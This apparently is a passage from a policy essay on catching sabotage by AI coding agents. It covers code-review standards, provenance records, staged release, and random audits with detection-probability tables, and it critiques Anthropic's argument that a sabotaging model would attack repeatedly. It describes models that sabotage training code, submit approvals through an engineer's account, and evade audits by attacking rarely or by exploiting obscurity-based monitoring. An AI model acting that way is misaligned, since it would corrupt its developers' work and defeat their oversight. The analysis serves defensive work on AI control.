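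SLSA also requires the approval to cover the final version, including any edits made during review. This is particularly useful with coding agents, which can rewrite a change minutes after a reviewer has read it.

An organisation can permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule such as two-party review. The examples are narrow: bots that move code between repositories, and Dependabot, which updates the outside components a project uses. A trusted robot may act only in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A general coding agent fits this definition poorly, because one engineer's instruction can determine what it writes. But the definition doesn't mention instructions or model weights, so a company could argue that its agent qualifies.

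NIST's guidance leaves more to the organisation, which decides whether to use code review, code analysis or both. Booth and colleagues define code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools, with or without a person. By these definitions, an AI "code reviewer" performs code analysis, and a company could rely on it alone. The draft suggests having expert reviewers look for backdoors and other malicious content, but only as an example of how to carry out a review.

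The draft may still change. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but at the end of May the project's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as the final one. NIST released that version in February 2022, before today's coding agents existed, and in July 2024 added a supplement on developing AI models.

More recently, two industry bodies, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Software Assurance Forum for Excellence in Code (SAFECode), recommended that AI-generated code go through the same testing, review and validation as human-written code (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). That rules out a lower standard for code written by agents, but a company that let an AI reviewer approve all code would also be treating both kinds the same.

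### Records of who wrote and approved a change

From Level 2 upwards, SLSA requires a record of how each version of the code came about, including who contributed and which rules the system enforced. The system must create the record at the time of the change, which makes it harder to invent a false history later.

The TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, describes a demonstration that extends such records to AI-assisted work. The demonstration records how an agent produced software and keeps the agent's operating instructions in the repository, where people can review them like code. It also requires a set number of human approvals, so that nobody can merge their own change. The records stay with the code if it moves to another hosting site.

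Records like these could make sabotage much easier to search for, though they don't detect it. If a company discovered that one version of a model had sabotaged a change, it could list everything else that version had written and search that first. This requires recording the model version as well as the account.

The records also identify approvers only by account, so they can be wrong about who approved a change. At Manji's company, agents submitted approvals through his account, and a tamper-proof record would have attributed those approvals to him. The public also couldn't use the records to find out how many sensitive changes at an AI company go unread, because SLSA guarantees access to them only for people who may already see the code. An outside auditor with that access could use them to estimate the number.

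### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users or machines, waits, and extends the release if no problems appear. Booth and colleagues recommend this, with built-in waiting times for customer feedback. They also recommend rollback (returning to an earlier version) and suggest that the system should automatically restore the last configuration known to work if an update fails.

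Staged releases suit failures that people or machines notice quickly. Suppose a change crashes one session in 1,000 and the company first releases it to 1% of its million daily users. If each of those 10,000 users starts one session, the company will see about ten crashes on the first day and can withdraw the change before it reaches the other 99%.

A staged release is rolled back only if something counts as a failure. An evaluation scorer that gives slightly wrong marks causes no crash or complaint, however long the company waits. A training-data filter may have no small group of users to try it first, because its first real use could be a full training run.

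A company can adapt the idea by running the old and new filters on the same sample of documents and having a person read the documents on which they disagree. If the change was meant only to keep technical manuals that the old filter removed, any other kind of text among those documents would be suspicious. Staff could also use the new scorer to re-mark saved answers and look at the marks that changed, or test an alert by staging the behaviour it should report. These checks let people judge a change by its results, without having to understand code that an AI wrote. They work less well when the sample leaves out the affected cases, or when a legitimate change alters so much that nobody can read all the differences.

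Rolling back the code also doesn't undo what the code has already done. Anthropic has had this problem with accidental errors in its training environments, the automatically scored tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. It checks these environments before training and found numerous faulty ones in time to fix them, but it missed some and trained Claude Mythos Preview on them. Fixing an environment afterwards doesn't change the model, so the developer has to train away the behaviour the model learned from it, return to an earlier saved copy, or repeat part of the training.

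Those are expensive decisions, and it isn't clear who would make them. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it or who can pause or restrict the model. The companies may well have assigned these powers internally. If they haven't, a sabotaged training run could continue for days while managers decided whether to stop it.

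### Auditing a share of the merged changes

Anthropic counts on people and AI systems to notice harmful code after it has been merged, when they work on something related or look for old bugs. This is useful but haphazard. A company could instead audit a fixed share of its merged changes, chosen at random.

Suppose that the company audits a share *f* of merged changes, an auditor recognises a sabotaged change with probability *d*, and a model has sabotaged *k* changes. The audit catches each one with probability *fd*, so it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. With *d* at 50%, the results are:

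| Sabotaged changes | 5% audited | 20% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 40% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

A 5% audit is therefore almost useless against a single sabotaged change, and its chance of catching at least one passes 50% only when there are 28 of them. The 50% assumed for *d* may also be too high. If auditors detected sabotage at the same rate as reviewers noticed the unchecked amount in an ordinary review, which was 21%, a 5% audit would have only a 19% chance of catching at least one of twenty sabotaged changes.

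The formula also assumes that auditors miss flaws independently. Suppose instead that they always recognise half the kinds of flaw and never the other half, and that the model uses only one kind. On average *d* is still 50%, but auditing all twenty changes would expose the model only half the time. AI auditors may be especially prone to this, given how much their misses seem to overlap.

Choosing what to audit can help more than auditing a larger random share. If sensitive code makes up 5% of what a company merges, reading all of it takes about as long as reading a random 5% of everything. But if auditors catch half of the sabotage they read, focusing on sensitive code raises the chance of detecting a single sabotaged change to it from 2.5% to 50%. The chance would still be 25% if the company had identified only half of the sensitive changes.

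Random audits are still worth keeping for the rest of the code, because a model may have learned which files get special attention. Anthropic says its monitoring relies to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", so inside knowledge would make it easier for a model to defeat. Random audits avoid that weakness because the audit rate doesn't reveal which changes an auditor will read.

For training code, the timing of an audit matters as much as its size. A company could let these changes merge quickly but have people read all of them before the next major training run. Reading them together would expose gradual drift that isn't visible in any single change. Carlucci and colleagues consider missing such drift a weakness of ordinary review. At the rule-of-thumb pace of 50 lines every ten minutes, 10,000 changed lines would take about 33 hours to read. Several people could share that work,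 and the delay would probably be tolerable for a run that lasts weeks.

### Whether a model that attacks once would attack again

Checks after the merge work better if a saboteur attacks several times. In April, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, it would probably do so more than once, and that monitoring would therefore probably find evidence of egregious behaviour.

The argument relies on the 63% chance, discussed earlier, that a model makes either no attack or more than one when it attacks at the rate most likely to produce exactly one. That figure includes the cases with no attack. The chance of exactly one attack is about 37%, and the chance of more than one is about 26%. So if the model attacks at all, it is more likely to attack once (about 58%) than more than once (about 42%).

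Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate of attack perfectly. This helps the defender if the model attacks too often, but not if it attacks too rarely:

| Expected number of attacks | No attack | Exactly one | Two or more | Two or more, if there is any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

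The chance of a repeat is above 50% only when the expected number of attacks exceeds about 1.3. The expected number could easily be lower for a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, which Anthropic considers the more plausible kind. But the calculation assumes that copies of the model decide independently. If they all react to a common situation in the same way, attacks will tend to come in groups, and a lone attack will be less likely than in the table.

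How much repetition helps also depends on the chance of catching each attack. With one expected attack, a check that catches half of all attacks would expose an attacking model 62% of the time. An audit that samples 5% of merged code and catches half of the attacks in its sample would do so only 3.9% of the time, little more than the 2.5% for a lone attack. Anthropic believes that its monitoring of agents' sessions detects most kinds of dangerous behaviour at a high rate, so its conclusion about monitoring could be right even though this step of the argument is weak. By the same reasoning, a company has little cause to rely on sparse audits of merged code.

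Anthropic also claims significant protection only against threats from which it can recover, and it excludes attacks that discourage later attacks by changing the model's weights or instructions. Sabotaged training code could fall outside Anthropic's argument on both counts, which is a strong reason to check such code before training begins.

A company that catches one attack may still miss others. After catching one, Anthropic expects to reverse the harm, look for similar actions and adjust its training. But it hasn't evaluated how well such investigations work, and it says they may not reliably catch subtle misalignment without unambiguous evidence. It is also less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident, and a single odd bug in a data filter might look like such a failure.

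### What the checks cost

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, 500 of which affect sensitive code. Suppose also that a person takes half an hour to read a change and recognises sabotage half the time.

| Check | Reading time per month | Delay | Chance of catching one sabotaged change to sensitive code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every change | 5,000 hours | Every merge waits | 50% |
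| A person approves changes to listed files | 250 hours | One merge in 20 waits | 50% if the file is on the list |
| People read all changes to listed files before a training run | 250 hours | The run waits | 50% if the file is on the list |
| Random audit of 5% of changes | 250 hours | None | 2.5%, after the merge |
| Staged release | Little | Each release waits | Depends on whether the harm is visible |

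Reading every change would take about 31 full-time reviewers, but reading only the sensitive ones would take fewer than two. Even with two reviewers for each sensitive change, the work would take a tenth of the time needed to read every change once.

The table probably overstates how well reading every change would work, because people with 10,000 changes to approve would be tempted to skim. In the password experiment, asking reviewers to look for security problems made them several times as likely to find the planted flaws. A few people who read only sensitive changes and know what to look for might catch more sabotage than a whole company of hurried reviewers.

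Most of that advantage depends on the list of sensitive files being right, and a mistake in the list is easy to overlook because a change to an unlisted file simply merges. Booth and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating approved exceptions to security requirements, and periodic re-evaluation would suit this list too. A random audit can also measure how complete the list is, if auditors note which unlisted changes should have gone to a person. If they read 200 unlisted changes and found four that should have, the company could estimate that about 190 of its 9,500 unlisted changes each month were sensitive, and that the list was catching only about 72% of the changes it was meant to catch.
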